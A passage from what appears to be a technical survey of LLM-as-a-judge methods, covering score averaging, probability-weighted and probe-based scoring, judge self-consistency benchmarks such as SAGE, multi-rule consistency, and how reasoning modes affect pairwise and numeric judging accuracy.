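Chiang and colleagues also averaged scores over one to five rationales per answer. This hardly changed TRACT's correlation but raised that of the judge trained with cross-entropy. According to the variance formula, averaging over rationales can help TRACT only if different rationales lead to different means, because taking the mean already removes the spread within each rationale. TRACT's rationales apparently led to similar means. The other judge printed a digit after each rationale, so averaging could reduce both the spread within rationales and the spread between them.

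*REAL* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. For each training item, the judge writes several rationales, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. A rationale is rated mainly by how close the mean score after it is to the correct score. A reward for exact matches would treat a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the answer deserves a 5, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such a reward lowered the correlations. With their own reward, Qwen3-32B's Pearson correlation was 0.084 higher than with supervised training and 0.183 higher than with no judge training.

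### Scores taken from inside the model

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested three ways to score an answer without relying on the digit the judge prints, after first measuring how much that digit varies between runs. Twelve judges scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, writing a new rationale each time. The steadiest judges gave their most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some judges did so in only 40% to 50%. This variation combines differences between rationales with the spread of scores that remains after a given rationale. But if that remaining spread was as narrow as Wang and colleagues measured, much of the variation must have come from differences between rationales.

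The first alternative is the probability-weighted mean score after a score-only prompt. The table compares it with the printed score on a ten-point scale. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with ties broken at random. The correlations are with ratings from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Accuracy, printed | Accuracy, weighted | Pearson's $r$, printed | Pearson's $r$, weighted |
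|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

For the first three judges, weighting improved choices between two answers by four to six points and left the correlations almost unchanged. Ties probably explain the difference. When two answers tie, their scores can't be used to choose between them, but a tie has little effect on a correlation over hundreds of answers. Weighting is therefore more useful for picking the best of several answers than for producing scores that track human ratings.

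The three Qwen models did worse with weighting on both measures. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Qwen models also split 10 into two tokens, which may have contributed. If the software read only the first token, 1, the best answers would have received the worst score. This would help explain why Qwen3 32B's weighted scores had a negative correlation (−0.11) with human ratings on BiGGen Bench.

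The comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting, because the printed scores came from a rationale-first prompt and the weighted scores from a score-only prompt with different wording. The published ten-point prompt also includes an instruction to give an integer between 1 and 5, which may have limited the printed scores.

The second alternative is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They worked about as well as printed scores for choosing between answers, but for most judges they correlated less strongly with the ratings.

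The third is a probe on the model's activations, similar to those that Haldar and colleagues trained on SummEval. It needs labelled examples of good and bad answers, but it can work when the output probabilities do not. Qwen3 14B's accuracy was 0.78 with a probe, compared with 0.64 with weighting. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, did not follow the score-only or yes-or-no prompts, but a probe on its activations still reached an accuracy of 0.73.

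### When the probabilities are unavailable

All of these methods need access to the model's internals or at least to its output probabilities. Chiang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of TRACT, because companies that sell access to proprietary models do not always provide the probabilities. Some services provide only part of the distribution. *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial interface that returns the 20 most probable tokens. That is normally enough for a five-point scale, but on a scale of 1 to 99 it leaves out at least 79 scores.

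When a judge runs in reasoning mode, the score probabilities may be of little use even if the provider returns them, because the hidden reasoning has already concentrated them on one score.

The fallback is to average repeated samples, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. Answers A and B each need 23 runs with or without rationales, because the variances are the same, but a score-only run takes much less compute. Smaller samples can still help. Yamauchi and colleagues saw a gain from averaging five direct scores. When the judge chooses between two answers, each sample is a vote, and a majority vote treats a narrow split like a consensus. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a calibration method for reasoning judges that uses the full pattern of votes instead.

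## Whether judges that write reasons contradict themselves less

Asking for reasons makes some judges contradict themselves less and others more. In the largest comparison so far, most judges were more consistent when they wrote reasons if the answers differed clearly in quality. If the answers were similar, the judges split almost evenly between more and less consistent. Nearly all the evidence concerns choices between two answers or yes-or-no verdicts, not numeric scores.

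### Three kinds of stability

A judge should repeat its 2 for the football summary on every run and keep its preference when two summaries swap places in the prompt. If it prefers summary A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it scores A above B, it should pick A when it compares the two directly.

A judge can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small judges on 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed 19 verdicts for Qwen3-4B and 47 for Qwen3-1.7B. *TrustJudge* reports that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its own choices between answers 23% of the time, and that its choices failed to form a consistent ranking 15% of the time. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also checks whether a judge reverses its verdict, as it should, when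 the prompt asks which answer is worse instead of which is better.

There is little evidence on whether writing reasons makes a judge's scores more repeatable. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, writing a rationale made GPT-4o's scores more repeatable mainly when the prompt left out guidance that the judge needed.

### How SAGE counts contradictions

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of judges' consistency with and without reasons. Its test suite, SAGE, needs no human labels because it checks a judge's verdicts only against each other. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders and picks a winner or declares a tie.

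Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes before answer $j$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge reverses the sign when the order is reversed. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which this fails:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\left[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right]$$

A judge that always picks the first answer has an IPI of 100%, and one that picks randomly between the two answers has an IPI of about 50%. A judge that calls every pair a tie has a perfect IPI of zero, which is a weakness of the measure.

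The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. TOV mostly counts the same failures as IPI, although it is meant to catch circular preferences. Whenever a swap produces conflicting verdicts, at least one of the two has to change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. When the judges wrote reasons, these changes made up roughly nine-tenths or more of every judge's TOV.

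Feng and colleagues built two sets of answers to the same questions. For the easy set, six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote one answer each. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality. Graduate-level researchers needed an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard one.

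Human judgments were also inconsistent, with an IPI of 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between people and are not a fair benchmark for a judge's agreement with itself.

### What changed without the reasons

The main SAGE prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. Feng and colleagues also ran a version that forbids the explanation and keeps almost all of the other wording. The table shows the IPI, where lower is better:

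| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasons | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
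| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 14.1% | 46.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 29.6% | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent when they didn't write reasons, with the largest drop for Llama 3.1 8B. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. When Feng and colleagues ran two of the judges ten times each, the standard deviation of the IPI was up to about 0.3 percentage points, as large as the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hard set.

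When the judges gave no reasons on the hard set, TOV rose most for Qwen3-30B, by 52% (from 6.4 to 9.8), and fell most for DeepSeek-V3, by 26% (from 7.4 to 5.5). The average IPI of all 13 judges rose only from 41.3% to 43.6%, and Qwen3-30B accounted for about three-quarters of that rise.

A developer can't predict from a model's general ability whether writing reasons will help it judge consistently. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the reasons on hard items and top models don't, but their results fit that pattern only loosely. GPT-4o-mini is one of the weaker models, yet its IPI improved by 8.5 points without reasons, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 wasn't a particularly steady judge to begin with. When it wrote reasons, it contradicted itself on more of the hard pairs than Qwen3-30B did.

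The version of Qwen3-30B in this test has no thinking mode, so its result is weak evidence about Qwen3 judges that reason before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do reason before answering, so the second prompt removed only their visible explanations.

Without reasons, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy mathematics questions, as one might expect. But nine became more consistent on the hard set, including DeepSeek-V3, whose IPI fell from 49.0% to 27.7%. Ties may explain this. If all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash reach the same correct result, a judge that declares a tie will be consistent, while one that must give reasons may find a trivial difference and favour a different answer when the order is reversed. Counting the ties under both prompts would test this explanation.

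In SAGE's one test with numeric scores, the judge scored each answer twice, and Feng and colleagues checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. When GPT-5-Chat gave reasons, its scores and choices matched on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. Removing the reasons lowered the match rate for nine of the 13 judges on the easy set and raised it for nine on the hard set. So for numeric scores too, reasons were more useful when the answers differed clearly.

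### Criteria that change from pair to pair

Feng and colleagues attribute many contradictions to what they call situational preference, in which the judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers, even when the question is the same. It might reward detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. Writing a rationale does little to prevent this, because the judge writes a new one in each call.

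Feng and colleagues tested the idea by having the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. The gain came from writing that stays fixed across comparisons, which fits the earlier evidence that a good rubric helps more than a rationale. Increasing the hidden reasoning of gpt-oss-120b from low to high also helped, but they describe the improvement as minor.

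Debate can also make a judge less consistent. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, in which several copies of a model debate the verdict in different roles. On the hard set, debate raised Qwen3-4B's IPI from 38.6% to 65.1%. Qwen3-30B's IPI was 51.8% with debate, lower than the 64.9% it had when giving only a verdict but higher than the 41.3% it had with an ordinary explanation and no debate.

In one debate, the question was about tektites, glassy objects that form when a meteorite hits the Earth. The first copy wrongly wrote that the Chicxulub impact had produced none, and marked down the answer that mentioned them. The other two copies accepted the claim and added arguments for it, and the debate ended with the wrong winner.

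### One rule at a time or all at once

A judge that checks a text against a list of rules can also contradict itself by finding that the text breaks one rule but complies with the whole list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges for this contradiction. They used 57 rules, simplified from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked all 57 in one call.

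In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant gives typical doses and says that in the parent's place it would probably try the supplement for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

Such changes were almost always toward leniency. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as being concise, but some were in rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, such as trying to prevent imminent harm.

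To measure the contradictions, Liao and colleagues coded a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. With $Y_C$ as the verdict on the whole list and $Y_{c_i}$ as the separate verdict on rule $i$, a judge is consistent if

$$Y_C = \max_i Y_{c_i}$$

With two rules, the judges failed this test on roughly 10% to 30% of the exchanges. With all 57, they failed it on 40% to 80%.

Some of that growth probably comes from checking 57 rules separately, which gives the judge 57 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag at least one rule for 44% of harmless replies. The number of rules can't explain the leniency, though, because that finding compares verdicts on the same rule.

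Liao and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with more structured reasoning. One prompt asked only for a verdict on the whole list of rules, another encouraged the judge to go through the rules one by one, and a third required a written verdict on every rule before the overall one. Requiring a verdict on every rule made Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, but made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent. All six judges could reason before answering under every prompt, so the experiment compares structured with unstructured reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

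When the judges had to write out their verdict on each rule, their overall verdict almost always matched that list. The contradiction was between the listed verdicts and those the same judge gave when it saw each rule alone, so someone who read only the written answer would find it coherent.

A judge may reason less about each rule when there are many. One reply urged a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" to drive instead of her drunker husband. When GPT-OSS-120B was given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it reasoned at length about drink-driving and found a violation. When it had 57 rules to check, it dismissed the same rule in two short sentences.

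Training reduced inconsistency more than prompting did. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Gemma-4-31B's overall verdicts match its separate ones, which cut the share of held-out exchanges with inconsistent verdicts from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model also wrote longer reasoning, averaging about 2,200 tokens instead of 1,600. The two best rewrites of the rules, which stated the order of priority among them, made 18% and 21% of exchanges newly consistent and 4% newly inconsistent.

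None of this shows which verdicts were right. Liao and colleagues note that they could just as well have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall ones. A rule can also reasonably mean something different when it is read alongside others, as when a list asks for answers that are both thorough and concise.

### Repeatable and wrong

If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but verdicts can also agree and all be wrong. Across the 13 SAGE judges, those with a higher IPI tended to make more errors on questions with known labels (Spearman's $\rho$ was 0.89). Two studies from 2026 show that repeatability is a much weaker guide to accuracy, but neither compared output formats, so they aren't evidence for or against asking for reasons.

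Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. Two of their judges combined test-retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |

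These figures come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Qwen 3 8B was again the most repeatable judge (0.979), but its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges. MiniMax M2.7 was much less repeatable (0.878) but had a kappa of 0.715, so a developer who chose between these two by repeatability would pick the less accurate judge.

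Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same problem with numeric scores. Two small judges running on local hardware scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people rated the same answers:

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Pearson's $r$ with people | Mean error | Average score relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points higher |
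| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate on every measure. Noisy human ratings don't explain this, since the average correlation between two of the human raters was 0.967. The two judges' scores also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with the human ratings, so adding a second judge as a check could have made the scores seem more accurate than they were.

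Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, and not only exact agreement.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
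5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would have flagged both judges in the first table, but position bias can miss a judge whose verdicts change in both directions. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts, almost as many as for Qwen 3 8B. Some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, but the low bias figure doesn't show how many there were, so it is safer to report the share of changed verdicts as well.

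The position check also works only when a judge chooses between answers. A judge that scores one answer at a time has no order to swap, so its developer needs to try some other change that shouldn't affect the score, such as the typos and synonyms that Choi and colleagues added to their prompts.

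## Which tasks benefit from reasoning, and what changes with models trained to reason

Reasoning helps a judge most when the judge can check an answer step by step, as in mathematics and coding. On safety questions, factual recall and easy chat, reasoning has much less effect and sometimes makes the judge worse. The large gains come from tests in which the judge chooses between two answers. In numeric scoring, reasoning models have often agreed with human ratings less closely than similar models that do not reason.

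### Hidden reasoning behind a score-only answer

Because a score-only prompt restricts only the visible answer, the score of a judge in reasoning mode can depend on a hidden trace just as it can on a visible rationale. If a researcher compares score-only and rationale-first prompts on such a judge and finds no difference, reasons may still matter, because the judge wrote some under both prompts. To separate the effects, the researcher has to vary the reasoning setting as well as the prompt:

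| Prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | No reasons before the score | Hidden reasons |
| Rationale-first | Visible reasons | Hidden and visible reasons |

None of the experiments below covers all four cells.

"Reasoning on" can also mean very different amounts of reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the average trace ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude, about the length of a sentence, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A fair report therefore gives the effort setting and the number of reasoning tokens the judge used. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) partly meets this standard. It repeated its main judgments at high reasoning effort but left its more expensive judges at the vendors' default settings, which readers can't interpret without token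 counts.

Hidden traces also limit what researchers can study. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their analysis of reasoning in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* because the model's traces are hidden.

### Planted errors and short explanations

Before reasoning models were common, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether visible explanations help a judge notice mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers and then added specific errors, such as misspelled words, a changed date or an incorrect calculation. People checked that each change deserved a lower score. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately, using either a score-only prompt or one that asked for an explanation and a score.

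The table shows how often the altered answer got a different score from the original:

| Change to the answer | Score-only | Explanation and score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in long-form writing | 27% | 43% |
| Factual errors | 33% | 46% |
| Failures to follow instructions | 29% | 43% |
| Reasoning errors | 78% | 75% |
| Harmless changes, such as paraphrases | 17% | 29% |

With explanations, the judge appeared to catch more errors (first three rows), but it also changed its score more often when nothing was wrong (last row). For factual errors, the gap between how often it changed its score after harmful and harmless edits was 16 percentage points without explanations and 17 with them. For reasoning errors, the gap fell from 61 points to 46. The measure counts any change of score, so a judge whose scores vary more will appear to catch more errors, and this could explain most of the apparent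 gain.

The same judge also chose between the original and the altered answer. Here, asking for an explanation cut its failures on instruction following from 83% to 67% and on factual errors from 52% to 46%. It made almost no difference for reasoning errors (36% and 35%) and slightly increased failures on long-form writing. It also reduced how often the judge correctly called two equally good answers a tie, from 93% to 74%.

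Some explanations mentioned the planted error even though the score did not change. Counting those cases as successes improved detection only slightly, so in most failures the explanation did not mention the error either.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models with a reasoning switch allow a cleaner test, because the weights stay the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, used three Qwen3 models as judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The judge saw two answers to each question and picked the better one, so these results are accuracies at pairwise choices and not measures of numeric scoring:

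| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Gain in points | Tokens relative to reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6.4 times |

(The token ratios come from runs in which the judge reasoned on more than 99% of the items.)

The gains from reasoning were concentrated in mathematics and coding, where the extra tokens also added the most accuracy per token. Safety and knowledge questions gained little, and some lost accuracy. A benchmark's average gain therefore depends on how much mathematics and coding it contains. Those two subjects make up 48% of RewardBench and 26% of JudgeBench, while RewardBench 2 has no coding category and is only 10% mathematics.

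In one published case, the judge had to choose between answers that counted the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, it chose the answer with more detailed explanations, even though it miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation (7 + 1 = 8) and chose the correct answer.

In the other, a medical question with several options, the judge reached the correct verdict only without reasoning. When it reasoned, it considered whether the answers should have discussed the patient's dominant arm and explained why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It then decided the question was really about vibration sense and chose the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case of reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. It may also show that the judge lacked medical knowledge, which more reasoning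 can't supply. Even the correct verdict was poorly supported, since the judge preferred the winning answer partly for its level of detail.

Both modes used a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict. The experiment therefore compares visible reasons alone with visible and hidden reasons together, and does not test score-only prompts. On mathematics and coding, a short explanation evidently did not provide the full benefit of a long trace.

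### Accuracy by type of question

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a similar test with even smaller Qwen3 models. They also used pairwise choices from RewardBench, but they showed the judge each pair in both orders. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Judge and mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
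| 0.6B, on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B, off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B, on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B, off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B, on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

All three judges gained about 19 to 21 points on RewardBench's "Reasoning" category, which consists of mathematics and coding problems, but at most 3.5 points on Safety. Both results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues.

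The 4B judge's gain of almost 19 points on Chat Hard is less expected. This category contains chat questions with deceptive answers, such as a polished reply to a slightly different question from the one the user asked. On ordinary chat, the judge gained one point, but it was already right 95% of the time. Reasoning can therefore help outside mathematics and coding when the judge has something definite to check, such as whether an answer follows the instruction. Zhang and colleagues combined easy and hard chat questions into one category, which could hide such a gain.

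Reasoning did not raise the smallest judge above chance on difficult items. The 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and safety both with and without reasoning.

For safety, a written rubric helped the two larger judges more than reasoning did. With reasoning off, a rubric raised the 1.7B judge's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5% and the 4B judge's from 84.2% to 95.3%. The rubrics specified what a correct refusal looks like and penalised unnecessary refusals, and reasoning alone may not supply these policy details. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics did better on safety at every model size, but the 0.6B judge's accuracy fell to 44.0% with a rubric.

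The pattern also held in other languages. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the 4B judge's accuracy by 20 points on mathematics and coding and by 11 on Chat Hard, but barely changed it on ordinary chat.

### Longer answers and other distractions

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes affect the 4B judge's verdicts. In the length test, another model lengthened the worse answer in each pair. With reasoning, the judge's consistency rose from 73.86% to 83.48%, averaged across two categories. It rose from 59.5% to 71.9% on Chat Hard and from 88.3% to 95.1% on mathematics and coding.

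Reasoning also raised average consistency when the two answers were swapped (from 83.4% to 91.3%) and when a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them was inserted (from 86.6% to 91.8%). The gain was smallest when the prompt attributed an answer to a named source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert. In that test, reasoning lowered consistency on Chat Hard by two points.

These results are more favourable than those of Feng and colleagues, who found that visible reasons made some judges less consistent. However, the more favourable results come from one small model, and a judge also counts as consistent if it prefers the worse answer both before and after that answer is lengthened.

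### How much more the reasoning costs

The results of the two Qwen3 experiments seem to conflict on how much computation reasoning requires. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning required 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation for the 4B judge, while Zhang and colleagues found that it used 6.3 times as many tokens.

Most of the difference arises because the first figure includes the computation needed to read the prompt, which is the same in both modes and makes up most of the total when the reply is short. For writing the reply alone, reasoning took 3.6 to 7.3 times as much computation, depending on the category, which is close to the token ratio.

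The same breakdown shows that the judge wrote explanations even with reasoning off. It used 18% to 30% as much computation on its reply as on reading the prompt, which is far too much for a verdict alone. So this experiment, too, compares visible explanations alone with visible explanations plus hidden reasoning.

Token use also varies with the questions. For Qwen3 4B, Zhang and colleagues measured a token ratio of 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, which contains general instructions, and 3.4 on WildGuardMix, which contains safety examples.

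### A router that decides when to reason

If reasoning helps on some questions and wastes tokens on others, a developer can try to predict which questions will benefit. Zhang and colleagues built a router, RACER, to do this. It is a small neural network that takes numerical representations of the question and the two answers and outputs the probability of switching reasoning on.

To train it, they ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs, recording whether each verdict was correct ($r$) and how many tokens it took ($c$). The router learns to maximise the average $r$ while keeping the average $c$ within a budget. It does this by putting a price $\lambda$ on computation, which rises when the router overspends and falls when the budget is loose. Leaving aside a term that keeps the router's choices slightly random, reasoning is worth paying for when

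$$r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}} > \lambda\,(c_{\text{on}} - c_{\text{off}})$$

where each $r$ is now the expected accuracy for that kind of item. If reasoning costs five extra units and $\lambda$ is 0.02, for example, it has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than ten percentage points.

A router trained on one mix of questions may fail on another. RACER therefore trains for the worst case among all mixes that are not too different from the training data:

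$$\max_\pi \min_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho,\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho,\pi}[c] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the router's policy, $C$ is the budget and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of nearby mixes. In practice, training gives extra weight to high-cost items and to items the judge did badly on. Zhang and colleagues switched off the extra weight on high-cost items for the main benchmark tests, so those tests do not show how well that weighting keeps the router within budget.

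With a budget of four times the cost of not reasoning, RACER beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. A test with a different pair of models had a more striking result. Llama 3.1 8B was the judge without reasoning, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was the judge with reasoning:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
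| Reason on a random selection of items | 76.1% | 3.2 |
| RACER | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.1 |

RACER could beat constant reasoning only because the reasoning judge got some items wrong that the other judge got right.

A simpler method is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. The Qwen3 models answered yes at least 99.5% of the time, so this saved almost no computation.

The results of Jayarao and colleagues suggest how much reasoning a perfect router could avoid. The 4B judge was correct only with reasoning on 2.7% of ordinary chat items, 6.2% of safety items, 16.6% of mathematics and coding items and 22.5% of Chat Hard items. It was correct only without reasoning on another 1.7% to 4.0% of items in each category. The judge sampled its replies and might have changed its verdict on a second run in the same mode, so some of these differences are chance variation that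 no real router could predict.

### Reasoning models that give numeric scores

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on two scoring tasks. For summaries, the judges gave scores using G-Eval's prompts. For translations, the judges listed the errors and rated the severity of each, which yields a numeric score. The table shows correlations with human ratings, and each cell lists the reasoning model's first. The summary columns use Kendall's $\tau$ on SummEval, and the translation column uses Pearson's $r$.

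| Reasoning model / counterpart | Summaries, average | Summaries, factual consistency | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.364 / 0.490 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.421 / 0.590 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.388 / 0.521 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.310 / 0.476 |
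| o3-mini (high effort) / GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.577 / 0.410 |

On the summary average, all five reasoning models did worse than their counterparts. They did better on factual consistency in only two of the five pairs, although it seems the criterion most likely to benefit from reasoning, because the judge can check each statement against the article, as with the football summary.

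These comparisons use different models rather than one model with reasoning turned on and off. DeepSeek-R1 had extra training that may have changed more than its reasoning, and Larionov and colleagues only assume that GPT-4o-mini is comparable to o3-mini.

Varying o3-mini's reasoning effort gives a cleaner comparison. Raising it from low to high increased the model's correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 for English–German translation and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese–English. The correlation hardly changed for Hebrew–English, and for summaries it stayed between 0.333 and 0.337 at all three effort settings.

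A long reasoning trace is also weak evidence that a score is accurate. When o3-mini judged translations at high reasoning effort, the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the size of its error was only −0.118. The correlation with the score itself was −0.474, so o3-mini tended to write more when it gave a lower score.

One published trace suggests how reasoning can harm a numeric score. DeepSeek-R1 found two minor errors in a translation but overestimated their severity. Under the usual weights, two minor errors lower the score by 2 points and two major ones lower it by 10. If a judge overestimates severity on some translations but not others, its correlation with human scores falls. A judge that only picks the better of two translations can often make the same mistake and still choose correctly.

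Zhan and colleagues found similar problems on newer translation data. Reasoning models reported errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free, and used too many tokens on easy items. Training the models on short, synthetic examples of human-style scoring reduced their reasoning by a factor of about 35 and brought their scores closer to human ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the combined measure of agreement rose by 8.7 points. As with structured reasoning in mathematics grading, the way these judges reasoned mattered more than the length of their reasoning.

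### Model size, task or metric

Model size doesn't explain why the pairwise and numeric results disagree. Both sets of experiments compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning version was 12.6 percentage points more accurate at pairwise choices, while Larionov and colleagues found that its numeric scores agreed less closely with human ratings on summaries and on all three translation pairs. Judges do need a minimum size, as the 0.6B judge shows, but the reasoning models also agreed less closely with human ratings on summaries at 32 and 70 billion parameters.

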